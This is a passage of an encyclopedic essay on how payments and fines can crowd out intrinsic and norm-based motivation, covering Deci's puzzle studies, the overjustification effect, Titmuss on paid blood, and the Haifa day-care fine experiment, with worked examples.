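# Crowding Out of Norms and Intrinsic Motivation by Extrinsic Incentives

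## What crowding out means and how it is measured

Crowding out happens when an outside reward or penalty weakens people's existing reasons for doing something. Psychologists and economists have studied it since the early 1970s. Because of crowding out, a payment for good conduct or a fine for bad conduct may achieve less than its designers expect, and may even make conduct worse.

A household chore shows the idea. A child mows the family lawn because everyone in the house helps out. The parents begin to pay for it. After a few weeks the child will not mow without the money, and the reluctance may spread to other chores. The economists Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, use this case, and add that all the parents they asked gave pocket money as a lump sum and put no price on single tasks. (They concede that the survey was small and unrepresentative.)

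When a child is paid to mow the lawn, the payment is an extrinsic incentive, meaning a reward or penalty that someone else attaches to an act. The money helps make up for the effort of mowing, and the change in behaviour that results from this alone is called the price effect. The payment may also change how the child regards the chore. This is called crowding out if it reduces the child's own willingness to mow, and crowding in if it increases it. If crowding out outweighs the price effect, so that a paid child mows less than an unpaid one, the result is a net reversal.

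### Enjoyment and duty

A person's "own readiness" can mean either intrinsic motivation or norm-based motivation. Intrinsic motivation is the readiness to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. The psychologist Edward Deci, whose definition Frey and Jegen adopt, described an intrinsically motivated person as one who "receives no apparent reward except the activity itself". Norm-based motivation is the readiness to do something because one believes it is a duty or that others rightly expect it.

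Few children mow lawns for pleasure, so the lawn example is mostly about a norm. Frey and Jegen also describe a girl in a violin class who lost interest in new and difficult pieces once she could earn gold stars for time spent practising. This example seems to be about enjoyment, but she earned stars for practice time regardless of how hard the pieces were, so the price effect alone might explain part of the change.

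Much of the literature uses one term for both enjoyment of an activity and moral motives such as duty. Frey and Jegen call civic virtue a form of intrinsic motivation and cite a Swiss survey about accepting a nuclear waste repository as evidence on it, although people don't accept a repository for enjoyment. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, a review of fifty experiments, use "social preferences" to cover motives that include altruism, reciprocity, ethical commitments and the pleasure of helping. Research on enjoyment is also applied to other motives. Promberger and Marteau (2013), in *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, found commentators on health policy citing the psychology of rewards as a reason not to pay people to look after their health, although that research rests largely on puzzles and drawing. People almost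 never stop smoking or lose weight for the sake of the activity, so those cases do not fit Deci's definition. Students dropping a puzzle after being paid to solve it is evidence about enjoyment, so separate evidence is needed to show whether a fine weakens a sense of duty.

Richard Titmuss argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood undermines the values that lead people to donate it, and Deci reported in 1971 that paying students to solve puzzles reduced the time they later spent on them unpaid. Researchers in the two literatures rarely cited each other. Bruno Frey brought the two together in economics. *Intrinsic Motivation in Economics* (Romaniuc, 2016), a history based partly on correspondence with Frey, recounts that Frey presented the idea at the University of Chicago in the 1980s, where George Stigler thought it "ridiculous" and junior colleagues advised him to read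 a textbook. Frey used the term "crowding-out effect" in *Motivation as a limit to pricing* (1993), and the title of his 1994 paper, *How Intrinsic Motivation is Crowded out and in*, covers both directions. Frey told Romaniuc that he had "no interest in defining" intrinsic motivation, which partly explains why the term came to cover duty as well as pleasure.

### The price effect and the crowding effect

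Frey's first formula, from 1990, was B = F(P, I), where behaviour (B) depends on the economic incentive (P) and intrinsic motivation (I). Romaniuc, crediting a referee, points out in a footnote that this formula cannot produce a net reversal, in which a larger incentive reduces the behaviour. If intrinsic motivation stays fixed, a larger incentive can only increase the behaviour, so a reversal requires intrinsic motivation to fall as the incentive rises.

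So motivation has to depend on the incentive. Write x for the behaviour, r for the incentive and m(r) for motivation, whether intrinsic or norm-based. A small increase in the incentive then changes behaviour by

dx/dr = ∂x/∂r + (∂x/∂m)(dm/dr)

The first term, the price effect, is the incentive's effect on behaviour when motivation is held fixed. The second term, the crowding effect, is motivation's effect on behaviour multiplied by the incentive's effect on motivation, dm/dr. Crowding out means dm/dr is negative. Whether behaviour increases or decreases then depends on which term is larger.

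Frey and Jegen derive the same split from a model of choice in which a person increases effort until the cost of a little more equals its benefit. An incentive lowers the net cost of effort (or, equivalently, raises the cost of shirking), which pushes effort up. It may also lower the benefit by reducing the satisfaction of doing the task, which pushes effort down.

Standard economic analysis usually assumes that the effects of incentives and other motives add up, with neither changing what the other contributes. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this the separability assumption, and both crowding out and crowding in violate it.

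### The presence of an incentive and its size

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call an incentive's effect on motivation categorical if it comes from the incentive's presence, and marginal if it is proportional to the incentive's size. Categorical crowding out lowers motivation as soon as someone offers a payment, however small, while marginal crowding out lowers it further with each unit of payment.

Suppose a volunteer gives 10 hours a month unpaid, so their motivation, m, accounts for 10 hours. Offering any payment lowers m to 6, and each unit of payment lowers it by another 0.5. Each unit also adds one hour through the price effect. For any positive payment r, then, m = 6 − 0.5r and the volunteer gives x = r + m = 6 + 0.5r hours.

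| Payment | Motivation | Hours given | Hours if motivation had stayed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 22 |

A payment of 2 reduces the hours worked from 10 to 7. The price effect adds 2 hours, the presence of any payment removes 4, and the size of the payment removes 1. The organisation has to pay 8 to get back to the 10 hours it received without paying. At a payment of 12, no intrinsic motivation is left, so each further unit of payment adds a full hour.

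The derivative alone would leave out most of this. At any positive payment it equals 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so a manager who already pays and tries paying slightly more will see hours rise and conclude that payment works. The loss of 4 happened when payment was first introduced, at zero, where the derivative does not exist. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes therefore use discrete changes in the incentive. In their model, motivation under an incentive equals its starting level × (1 + a categorical term + a marginal term × the size of the incentive). The volunteer's starting level is 10, the categorical term is −0.4 and the marginal term is −0.05. Because the starting level multiplies both terms, the same incentive crowds out more motivation in people who start with more, and it cannot crowd out any in someone who starts with none.

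In a study summarised by Frey and Jegen, Frey and Lorenz Goette found that receiving any payment was associated with about four hours' less work among Swiss volunteers. Larger payments were associated with more work, but volunteers who received the median payment still worked less than unpaid ones.

Laboratory experiments can measure crowding out more closely because the experimenter sets the payoffs and so knows what a purely selfish player would do. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes re-analysed an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala (2008) in which 192 German students contributed to a common project, with a bonus for the highest contributor in some conditions. A player who cared only about money would have contributed 25 units with no bonus, 30 with a low one and 50 with a high one. The students contributed 37.04, 38.27 and 53.12 on average. The excess over the selfish amount, which money cannot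 explain, was therefore about 12 units with no bonus, 8 with a low one and 3 with a high one.

To separate the categorical from the marginal part, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes drew a straight line through the two bonus conditions. The marginal crowding out is the difference between the line's slope of 0.31 and the 0.42 that selfish players would have shown. Extended back to a bonus of almost zero, the line gives a contribution of 34.55, compared with 37.04 with no bonus. That drop is the categorical part, about a fifth of what social preferences had been adding. The division between the two parts, though not the overall shrinkage, depends on assuming that contributions rise linearly with the bonus, which the experiment could not check because a straight line fits any two points.

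The presence of an incentive can also strengthen motivation. In an experiment by Juan Camilo Cárdenas that the same review covers, Colombian villagers played a game about harvesting a shared resource. With no fine for taking too much, they took 44 percent less than a selfish player would have. With a small fine, they took 55 percent less than a selfish player would have under the same fine. A larger fine had almost no further effect. This is categorical crowding in, because the villagers seem to have responded to the existence of the fine and hardly at all to its size.

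### Three findings that need different tests

In a paper's abstract, "crowding out" can mean that an incentive had a weaker effect than expected, that its net effect was the opposite of what was intended while it was in place, or that people did less of the encouraged behavior after it ended than they would have done had it never been offered. Evidence for one of these results does not establish the others.

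A weaker response is the hardest form of crowding out to detect, because the incentive still works. At a payment of 12, the volunteer gives 12 hours, up from 10. The payment would look successful in a trial comparing paid with unpaid volunteers, although all the original motivation has gone. Detecting the loss requires an estimate of what people would have done had their motivation stayed the same, as in the last column of the table. Many experiments have no such benchmark, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe inferring from a positive effect that no crowding out occurred as a common mistake. Outside the laboratory the benchmark is a guess, so a weak response to a bonus may mean either that crowding out occurred or that people did not much want the money.

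Measuring a net reversal takes a simpler comparison, between people with the incentive and people without it while it is in force. There was a net reversal in the Swiss repository survey, where 50.8 percent of respondents said they would accept the facility in their community, but only 24.6 percent did when the question added that parliament had decided to compensate residents. The size of the offer (2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 francs a year) made no significant difference. This looks like a categorical effect on norm-based motivation, though it is an effect on survey answers, and the same people answered both versions of the question.

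Anecdotes are even weaker evidence. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes open with one recalled by the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked in the Executive Office of the President in the early 1950s. Staff there gladly came in on Saturdays until the President ordered overtime pay for it, after which Saturday meetings "virtually disappeared". The pay may have spoiled the staff's sense of importance. But overtime also made the meetings expensive for the office, and a chairman with a budget might have stopped calling them, in which case the price effect on the employer would fully explain the change.

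Whether a study finds crowding out can depend on how the term is defined. Promberger and Marteau, following what they take to be economists' usage, reserve "motivation crowding out" for effects that run opposite to the price effect. A trial in which payment increases the behaviour is therefore evidence against crowding out by their definition, but inconclusive by that of Bowles and Polanía-Reyes.

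Psychologists have mostly looked for a shortfall after the reward ends. They usually use the free-choice measure, which is the time a person spends on an activity when no reward is on offer and other things are available to do. The comparison group has to be people who never had the reward, since anyone may tire of a puzzle after half an hour. Behaviour during the payment doesn't show whether motivation will recover once the payment stops. At a payment of 8, the volunteer gives 10 hours, the same as before the payment. If the organisation then stops paying, the volunteer continues to give 10 hours if motivation recovers, but only 2 if it stays where the payment left it.

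Even a clear shortfall can have more than one explanation. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes give the example of their own move to Italy, where they both now eat more pasta. Their tastes may have changed, or they may only be following local custom, and what they eat back home would show which. By the same logic, they treat an effect that outlasts its incentive as a sign that preferences may have changed, though they acknowledge that there are usually other possible explanations. The child who refuses to mow for free may no longer feel any duty to help, or may be holding out for the money.

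Promberger and Marteau discuss a review of 19 studies of payments for quitting smoking. Smokers with an incentive quit more often while it lasted, and afterwards did neither better nor worse than the control group. This is evidence against a net reversal, in which payments reduce quitting overall, and gives no sign of a later shortfall. The studies cannot show whether crowding out made the payments less effective than they could have been. They are also weak evidence about duties that people already perform, because the participants had not yet managed to quit, so there was little quitting for the payments to reduce.

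## The view that rewards weaken interest in an activity

The psychologists' case begins with a person who already enjoys an activity. Deci's *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971) opens with a boy who is paid to mow lawns, as in Frey and Jegen's later example, but who enjoys the work. Behaviourists, who explained behaviour by the rewards and punishments that follow it, dominated psychology at the time. They expected people to do more of an activity while they were rewarded for it, and to return gradually to their earlier level once the reward stopped. Deci predicted that the boy would end up less interested in mowing than he was before he was paid.

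### Deci's experiments with puzzles, headlines and praise

Deci tested this on 24 university students using Soma, a puzzle whose blocks fit together into many shapes. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes the procedure. Each student came to three sessions on different days and tried to copy shapes from drawings. Midway through a session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext and told the student to do whatever they liked. The room contained magazines and more puzzles. The experimenter secretly timed how long the student kept working on the puzzles, and this time was the free-choice measure.

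No one expected money in the first session. In the second, 12 of the students earned $1 for every puzzle they solved, while the other 12 knew nothing about the payment. In the third, the experimenter told the paid students that the budget had covered only one session, so neither group was paid. Deci then compared how much the time each group spent on the puzzles had changed between the first break and the third.

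Lavorata (2013), in *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, reports that the change in puzzle time was 77.6 seconds lower in the paid group, about a sixth of the eight-minute break. While the money was on offer, the paid students had spent more time on the puzzle than the unpaid ones. Zviran's *Monetary Reward Damages Intrinsic Drive*, a consultancy's rough summary, gives about five minutes of puzzle time in the second break for the paid students and three and a half to four for the unpaid ones.

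The result was only marginally significant. Secondary accounts disagree about whether the unpaid students' time fell slightly or held steady, and any rise would account for part of the 77.6 seconds. Richard Ryan built self-determination theory with Deci, but in *Beyond Reinforcement* he and his co-authors call the study underpowered, doubt that a break in the middle of a session felt truly free, and think the 1971 paper would very likely not be published today.

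In Deci's second experiment, two teams of four students wrote headlines at a college newspaper. One team received 50 cents a headline for three weeks, until Deci told them the money had run out. Afterwards the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the formerly paid team hardly improved. Deci took speed as a sign of interest, which is debatable. With only one team in each condition, any other difference between the teams could also explain the result.

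The third experiment repeated the puzzle sessions with another 24 students, but used praise instead of money. In the praised group, the experimenter told students who solved a puzzle that they had done very well, and those who failed that it was a hard one and they had been making good progress. The praised students' free-choice time stayed about the same, while that of the unpraised students declined.

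In 1972 Deci moved to a simpler design, with random assignment, a single session and a free-choice period at the end. Paying students to solve puzzles again reduced the time they spent on them afterwards, but paying them just for turning up did not. Praise increased puzzle time among men but not women, which Deci had not predicted.

### The nursery-school drawing study

A 1973 study by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett separated the effect of receiving a reward from the effect of expecting one. The children were 40 to 64 months old, attended a nursery school on the Stanford University campus, and already liked drawing. The researchers randomly assigned them to three conditions. Children in the expected-award condition agreed to draw to win a fancy "good player" certificate. Those in the unexpected-award condition weren't told about the certificate but received one after drawing.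 The remaining children drew and received no award.

Days later, the children could use the drawing materials again during free play while observers watched from behind a one-way mirror. Children who had drawn for the certificate spent 8.59 percent of their time drawing, compared with 16.73 percent for those who had received nothing and about 18 percent for those whose certificate came as a surprise. (Lavorata reports the first two figures as percentages of children, but they are average shares of time.) Only the children who had expected the award drew significantly less than they had before the experiment.

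Including children who received a surprise award makes this a better test than Deci's. They did the same drawing and received the same certificate as the children who expected it, so neither the certificate nor having already drawn once can explain the drop in interest. The groups differed in whether the children knew about the award while drawing.

### Overjustification

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett explained the result in terms of overjustification, an idea they drew from self-perception theory. According to that theory, people infer why they acted partly from what they did and the circumstances, much as an onlooker would.

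A girl who draws without being offered a reward has only one obvious explanation for her behaviour, which is that she likes drawing, and she comes to think of herself as someone who does. A second girl, who likes drawing just as much, draws after an adult promises her a certificate. Her behaviour has two explanations, either of which would be enough, which is why the effect is called overjustification. Because the certificate is the more conspicuous explanation, she concludes that she drew to get it and gives less weight to her own liking. When she next sees the pens and there is no certificate, the reason she remembers for drawing is missing, so she plays with something else.

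The weak point in this explanation is its assumption that children attribute their playing to the reward. Kruglanski, Alon and Lewis (1972) gave fifth-grade children rewards for playing games and found that their interest in the games fell. When asked a week later why they had played, only 2 of the 36 rewarded children mentioned the reward. Children may make this inference without being able to report it, but then it is hard to show that they make it at all.

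### Cognitive evaluation theory

Deci's own explanation, cognitive evaluation theory, relies on two psychological needs rather than on an inference about motives. One is autonomy, the sense of being the source of one's actions. Deci took this idea from the psychologist Richard de Charms, who contrasted feeling like the "origin" of one's behaviour with feeling like a "pawn" moved by outside forces. The other is competence, the sense of being effective at what one does. An activity stays interesting in itself as long as it satisfies these needs.

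Any reward can affect how autonomous and how competent people feel. It has a controlling aspect, because it puts pressure on them to do a particular thing, and an informational aspect, because it may show them how well they are doing. If people mainly notice the pressure, they begin to feel that they are acting because of the reward. They feel less autonomous, find the activity less satisfying, and do less of it when the reward is gone. If they mainly notice the evidence that they are good at the activity, they feel more competent and their interest grows. *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (Deci and Ryan, 1987) extended this distinction to events and surroundings in general, which can either promote choice or press people toward a particular outcome.

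Researchers can test the theory's claim about autonomy without offering a reward. Ryan and colleagues describe an experiment in which children aged four to six ate more vegetables when they could choose which one to have. This fits the theory, but the children may also have eaten more because they could pick a vegetable they felt like eating that day.

### What the two explanations predict

Both explanations concern what a reward means to the person who gets it, so both imply that the effect depends on the kind of reward. A reward is contingent if it depends on starting a task, finishing it or doing it well.

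| Reward | Effect on later interest under overjustification | Effect on later interest under cognitive evaluation theory |
|---|---|---|
| Prize that comes as a surprise | None | None |
| Praise | None, if unexpected | Rise, unless it sounds like pressure |
| Payment for turning up | Little or none | None |
| Payment for taking part in the task | Fall | Fall |
| Payment for finishing the task | Fall | Fall, perhaps softened by a sense of success |
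| Payment for doing well | Fall | Fall or rise, depending on how it comes across |

The nursery-school result supports both explanations equally, because a surprise reward cannot have been the child's reason for drawing and cannot have put pressure on the child during the drawing. Payment for turning up does not distinguish between the explanations either, because it gives students a reason to come to the laboratory but not to work on the puzzle, and it does not press them to solve it.

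Overjustification and cognitive evaluation theory differ on the effect of praise. Overjustification explains why unexpected praise should not reduce interest, but not why it should increase it. Cognitive evaluation theory predicts an increase because praise conveys competence. Deci's results only weakly support cognitive evaluation theory, because the groups were small and the results differed between men and women.

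Payment for doing well is the hardest case for cognitive evaluation theory. It can feel more controlling than payment for taking part, since the person has to meet someone else's standard, but earning it also shows that they met that standard. Ryan, Mims and Koestner (1983), in *Relation of reward contingency and interpersonal context to intrinsic motivation*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that payment for doing well had sometimes raised interest and sometimes lowered it, compared with payment for simply doing the task.

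A theory that allows for either result could be made to fit any result after the fact, so researchers have to decide in advance which aspect of a reward will stand out. Ryan, Mims and Koestner tried this with 96 college students working on puzzles, varying both the type of reward and how the experimenter gave it. Praise increased later interest when it was given as information, but not when it was given in a controlling way. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) later tested the theory's predictions on pooled data in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*.

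Evidence is weaker that rewards affect interest by changing how competent people feel or whether they see themselves as the cause of their actions. Boal and Cummings (1981) found that interest could change when neither of these perceptions did, and Phillips and Lord (1980) found that rewards changed people's sense of competence but not their interest. The theory may therefore correctly predict which rewards do harm without correctly explaining how.

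### Whether intrinsic and extrinsic rewards are separate things

This view assumes that researchers can tell intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. Bardach and Murayama (2025), in *The role of rewards in motivation*, doubt that they can do so cleanly. A student may love programming and also want the salary that comes with it. Someone playing a history game may collect badges while becoming absorbed in the Roman Empire, and an observer cannot tell from the playing alone which of the two keeps them going. A school grade is an extrinsic reward, but a pupil interested in the subject may use it to judge their own progress, which is satisfying in itself.

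Bardach and Murayama propose that both kinds of reward feed a single learning process. Someone notices a gap in what they know, expects that filling it will feel good, and looks for the answer. Finding it is rewarding, which makes them more likely to look for answers again, just as food or money would. As people learn more about a subject, they notice more gaps, the subject seems more important to them, and new material becomes easier, so their interest can sustain itself for years without payment.

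On this view, an outside reward can help at the start. A pupil who finds history dull may begin reading about it for a sticker and then discover that it is interesting. Bardach and Murayama call this motivation transformation. They point to an experiment by Judy Cameron and colleagues (2005), in which undergraduates were rewarded for their performance over an extended period of learning and afterwards showed more interest in the task, both in what they freely chose to do and in what they reported. Cognitive evaluation theory can also explain this result, since the students could see from the rewards that they were doing well. Bardach and Murayama also raise the possibility that an outside incentive could interrupt the process once interest is sustaining itself, and they call for research on this.

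A shared learning process does not produce such harm by itself. The reinforcement-learning models that Bardach and Murayama build on assume that a person keeps a running estimate of how rewarding an activity is and corrects it after each experience. In a simple version,

new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose a puzzle gives 4 units of enjoyment and a payment adds 6. The puzzle's value starts at 4, climbs toward 10 while the payment lasts, and sinks back toward 4 when it ends. It never drops below 4. This is the behaviourists' prediction, a return to the earlier level. For value to end up lower than it began, the enjoyment itself has to shrink, for instance because a student who is watching the badges stops noticing interesting questions.

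Disappointment could also cause a fall. Someone who expects nearly 10 units from a puzzle may give up on the first unpaid one, which yields only 4. Bardach and Murayama mention this "contrast" explanation in a footnote. It fits the nursery-school data, because children who had drawn for a certificate had more reason to expect another than children who received one as a surprise. Disappointment should fade as expectations adjust, whereas a child who has come to see drawing as something one does for awards might stay away from it, so researchers cannot distinguish the two explanations with a single later observation period.

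Self-determination theorists had addressed the blurred line between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation well before Bardach and Murayama wrote. Their main distinction is now between autonomous and controlled motivation. Ryan and Deci accept that much of what people do, especially at school, is not enjoyable in itself. People may pursue an outside goal because someone is pushing them or because they endorse the goal as their own, so the programmer who wants a good salary can be fully autonomous. Mixed motives are not a problem for this version of the theory, because it depends only on whether the person feels pushed. But researchers must then rely on people's reports of how a reward felt, or on their own judgements about it, whereas Deci had only needed to time how long people spent on an activity.

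Brain imaging has not settled the matter. In 2010 Kou Murayama and colleagues scanned people in Japan while they played an enjoyable game with a virtual stopwatch. Half could earn money for each success, and the others received a comparable sum afterwards as a surprise. Given a free choice later, those who had played for money played less than the others. In a second session, when nobody could earn money, success also produced a weaker response in their striatum and midbrain, areas that respond to rewards. Ryan and colleagues interpret this as the neural counterpart of lost interest. But in the first session the game had activated the same areas in both groups, including in people who expected no money, as one would expect if money and enjoyment shared a reward system. The weaker response in the second session could also reflect disappointment.

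### Why findings about interest do not carry over to duty

Either mechanism needs further argument before it can be applied to norm-based motivation, such as the motivation to return a lost wallet or collect a child on time.

Overjustification changes what people believe about their own likes, which need not change their sense of duty. A man who is paid to visit his elderly neighbour may conclude that he goes for the money and still believe that he ought to go. Cognitive evaluation theory also has trouble explaining how incentives would weaken a sense of duty. A duty already limits what a person feels free to do, so an incentive that adds pressure does not obviously remove the person's reason for acting. The theory's later account of self-endorsed goals fits duties better, since people can hold a duty as their own value, but experiments on enjoyable puzzles do not test that account.

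The free-choice measure does not suit duties either, because a sense of duty shows itself when people would rather be doing something else.

An experiment with toddlers by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) comes closest to connecting the research on interest in an activity with the research on norms. Children about 20 months old helped an adult pick up dropped or out-of-reach objects nearly 90 percent of the time. Some then received a toy cube each time they helped, some received praise, and the rest got no response. Later, when no rewards were offered, the children who had received cubes helped less often than either of the other groups. So a reward can reduce helping as well as drawing. But children that young probably help because they want to, and they are unlikely to have much idea of obligation.

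## The view that a fine or payment turns a duty into a purchase

The argument that payment can weaken a duty began with a British debate over whether to pay blood donors. Richard Titmuss, a professor of social administration in London, joined it in 1970 with *The Gift Relationship*. The historian John Stewart recounts that Cooper and Culyer, on the free-market side, had concluded that payment could be "both sensible and humane". Titmuss answered them by comparing Britain, where donors were unpaid, with the United States, where blood banks bought much of their supply.

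### Titmuss on paid blood

A review of the book in The New York Review of Books gives his main figures. Between 1965 and 1967, about half of American blood came from people who sold it. Another 40 percent came from people building up credit in case their family needed blood, or replacing blood they had already received. True volunteers gave 7 percent. Between 3 and 4 percent of American transfusion patients caught hepatitis, compared with less than 1 percent in Britain. About 30 percent of the blood collected in America was wasted, compared with about 2 percent in Britain.

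The argument about hepatitis doesn't depend on payment crowding out volunteers' sense of duty. Unlike an unpaid donor, someone who sells blood to get by has a reason to hide an illness. Payment also attracted poor and sick people, including drug users, among whom hepatitis was common.

Titmuss also wrote that the trade in blood "represses the expression of altruism, erodes the sense of community". According to AcaWiki's summary of *The gift relationship*, he believed that payment reduced both the supply and the quality of blood. His daughter, writing for openDemocracy, describes how this might work. People give blood to help strangers they will never meet, but once money is on offer, blood becomes a commodity and the wish to give it weakens. This could affect even donors who turn the money down, because they are giving away something that other people sell.

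His figures cannot establish this. Suppose volunteers give 100 units of blood a year, and blood banks then begin to buy another 900. The volunteers' share falls from 100 percent to 10 percent, even though each of them gives as much as before. The 7 percent figure for America could have arisen the same way. Titmuss needed to know how much Americans would have given if nobody had been paid, and Britain is a poor guide to that. It organised its blood service differently, and the reviewer suspected that British surgeons also needed less blood because they did fewer of the operations that use the most. Researchers ran trials of payment only later.

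The economist Kenneth Arrow took up the argument in 1972. As Gneezy (2000) reports, Arrow predicted that a rising price would eventually increase the supply of blood. This is compatible with Titmuss's claim, because a volunteer could give less for a small payment than for none, but more for a large one. The philosopher Singer defended Titmuss in *Altruism and Commerce*, but he and Arrow agreed that Titmuss's book raised large questions of both fact and value, which Titmuss tended to argue together. The sociologist Healy, in *Last Best Gifts*, calls the book a strong mix of facts and moral charges. He lists among its claims that paid suppliers drive volunteers away and that altruism is morally better for society than a market.

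### The Haifa day-care study

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment on an everyday duty, collecting a child on time. It ran between January and June 1998 in ten private day-care centres in one part of Haifa, Israel. The centres took children aged one to four and were open from 7:30 until 16:00. The contract parents signed gave these hours but did not specify what would happen if they came late. When a parent was late, a teacher waited with the child. Teachers took turns doing this and knew when they were hired that it was part of the job. Parents rarely arrived after 16:30.

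For the first four weeks, the researchers only recorded the number of late pickups. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres put up a notice on the board that parents checked every day. The notice was headed "Fine for Coming Late" and announced a charge of 10 new Israeli shekels (then about $2.70) for each child collected after 16:10. The centres added the fines to parents' monthly bills. The money went to the owner, and the teacher who stayed late received nothing extra. The other four centres had no fine and served as a control group.

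The six centres cancelled the fine at the start of week 17 with another notice, which gave no reason. Principals told parents who asked that the fine had been a trial and that the results were being evaluated. Counting continued for four more weeks, for a total of 20.

The fine was small, at NIS 10 for each late pickup. Parents paid NIS 1,400 a month for each child, so one late pickup added 0.7 percent to the bill, and coming late on 20 days in a month would have added NIS 200, or about 14 percent. A babysitter earned NIS 15 to NIS 20 an hour, so NIS 10 would have bought 30 to 40 minutes of babysitting. Few parents were more than half an hour late, so the fine was roughly what a babysitter would have charged for the same wait, or somewhat more if they were only 15 minutes late. The fine for illegal parking in Israel was NIS 75, but drivers often escaped it, whereas a late parent was certain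 to be noticed.

Gneezy and Rustichini report an average number of late pickups per week for each centre. Averaging these across the centres in each group gives the following:

| | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fined centres | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups in the fined centres roughly doubled, while those in the control centres fell slightly. To estimate the effect of the fine, one can subtract the change in the control centres from the change in the fined centres, a calculation known as a difference in differences. For the weeks when the fine was in force, it gives

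(16.38 − 8.00) − (9.18 − 10.00) = 8.38 + 0.82 = 9.2

extra late pickups per centre per week. For the four weeks after the fine ended, it gives

(18.71 − 8.00) − (8.25 − 10.00) = 10.71 + 1.75 = 12.5.

The calculation assumes that without a fine, lateness in the six fined centres would have changed as it did in the other four. Before the fine, the six centres averaged two fewer late pickups a week than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant and neither group showed a trend.

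Lateness rose after the fine was introduced, though a price effect alone would have reduced it. It also did not return to its earlier level when the fine ended. But most parents still came on time. The six centres had 202 children, or about 34 each. If each child was collected separately five days a week, a centre had about 168 pickups a week, of which about 5 percent were late before the fine and 11 percent after it was introduced.

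Cancelling the fine made almost no difference to how often parents came late. In the weekly counts, publicly available as OpenIntro's *Daycare fines* dataset, the fined centres averaged 6.5 late pickups in the first week of the fine, slightly fewer than before. The control centres had a quiet week too, so this is little evidence that the fine deterred anyone at first. The average then rose to 11.3, 14.2 and 17.2 over the next three weeks. It was 18.5 from week 9 to week 16, and 18.7 after the fine ended. The average for the whole fine period, 16.4, is lower only because it includes the weeks when lateness was still climbing, so the table could make the increase after the fine ended look larger than it was.

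Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only ten centres. Weekly late pickups rose by between 5.3 and 12.9 in each of the six fined centres, and by no more than 0.8 in any control centre. There are 210 ways to choose six centres out of ten, so if the fine had no effect, the probability that a random draw would pick the six with the largest increases is 1 in 210. The small sample is more of a problem for applying the result elsewhere, since all ten centres were in one part of one city.

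Gneezy and Rustichini began with twelve centres but left out two because their records were incomplete. They do not report whether those two had imposed the fine. If both had, and lateness in them had not changed, the average increase across the eight fined centres would have been 6.3 instead of 8.4, which is still large. The omission could therefore have exaggerated the effect but is unlikely to have created it. Later researchers have raised other doubts and tried to repeat the result.

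### Three norms for three facts

Gneezy and Rustichini offer an explanation based on social norms. They use the sociologist James Coleman's definition, in which a norm about an action exists when other people, rather than the person acting, hold the socially recognised right to control it. Others may punish a person who breaks a norm, or the person may feel guilty if they have internalised it.

In this account, a parent before the fine sees a teacher who stays late as kind. The contract covers the day until four o'clock, and any care after that is a favour. The parent follows a norm that people should accept free help "with restraint", and so tries not to be late often. Under the same norm, people may buy as much as they like of anything offered at a price.

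The second half of the norm applies to the fine only if parents regard it as a price. It is not obvious that they would, because the notice called it a fine and it was an odd price. Parents paid nothing for being nine minutes late, but NIS 10 for being either eleven minutes or half an hour late. Gneezy and Rustichini therefore add another norm, "A fine is a price." Parents who accept it can come late, pay and feel no guilt. They now consider whether another half hour is worth NIS 10, instead of whether it is fair to keep the teacher waiting.

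These two norms explain why lateness rose, but they also imply that it should have fallen when the fine ended, because the teacher was again doing an unpaid favour. Gneezy and Rustichini doubt that four weeks was too short for parents to change back, since parents had taken only two or three weeks to double their lateness after the fine began. They propose a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity," under which parents still see late care as something they buy, now at a price of zero.

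Gneezy and Rustichini acknowledge that needing three norms to explain three facts "may not look optimal". They chose each norm to fit a result they already had, so the results cannot also confirm the norms. They say that a real test would need independent evidence that people hold these norms. They also offer a game-theoretic account, in which parents learn from the fine how lenient the owner is, and conclude that their data cannot rule out either explanation.

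The weekly counts of late pickups fit the norm account badly in one respect. If parents had come to treat late care as a purchase, they should have bought more of it when the price fell from NIS 10 to nothing, yet the count rose only from 18.5 to 18.7. If NIS 10 was too little to matter to them, then they did not weigh the price much while it was in force either, and "buying" only loosely describes what they were doing.

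Another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini gives this view some support. Participants were paid NIS 60 to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. One group was told nothing about further payment, and the others were promised NIS 0.10, NIS 1 or NIS 3 for each correct answer. The people promised NIS 0.10 did worst, even though the chance to earn up to NIS 5 extra gave them no reason to try less than those promised nothing extra. Gneezy and Rustichini conclude that offering no payment differs from offering a very small one, because mentioning payment turns something people owe into something they sell. The result supports the idea that a small payment can change how people see a task. However, the experiment did not test whether the change lasts after the payment stops, which is the part of the norm account that most needs support.

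Later retellings are more confident. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Using experiments to study economic behaviour* compares lateness under the fine to vegetables or ice cream, which anyone may buy, and suggests that parents seem to have permanently changed their view of what was acceptable. The researchers stopped counting four weeks after the fine ended, so the study cannot show that the change was permanent. They also counted late pickups without measuring what parents considered acceptable, so the account of what parents thought is an inference from those counts.

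### The Swiss siting survey

A fine lets people buy their way out of a duty, while a payment for doing the duty gives them something to sell where they once owed it. The main evidence for the payment case is a Swiss survey about a nuclear waste repository, conducted among people living where it might be built (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997, *The Cost of Price Incentives*).

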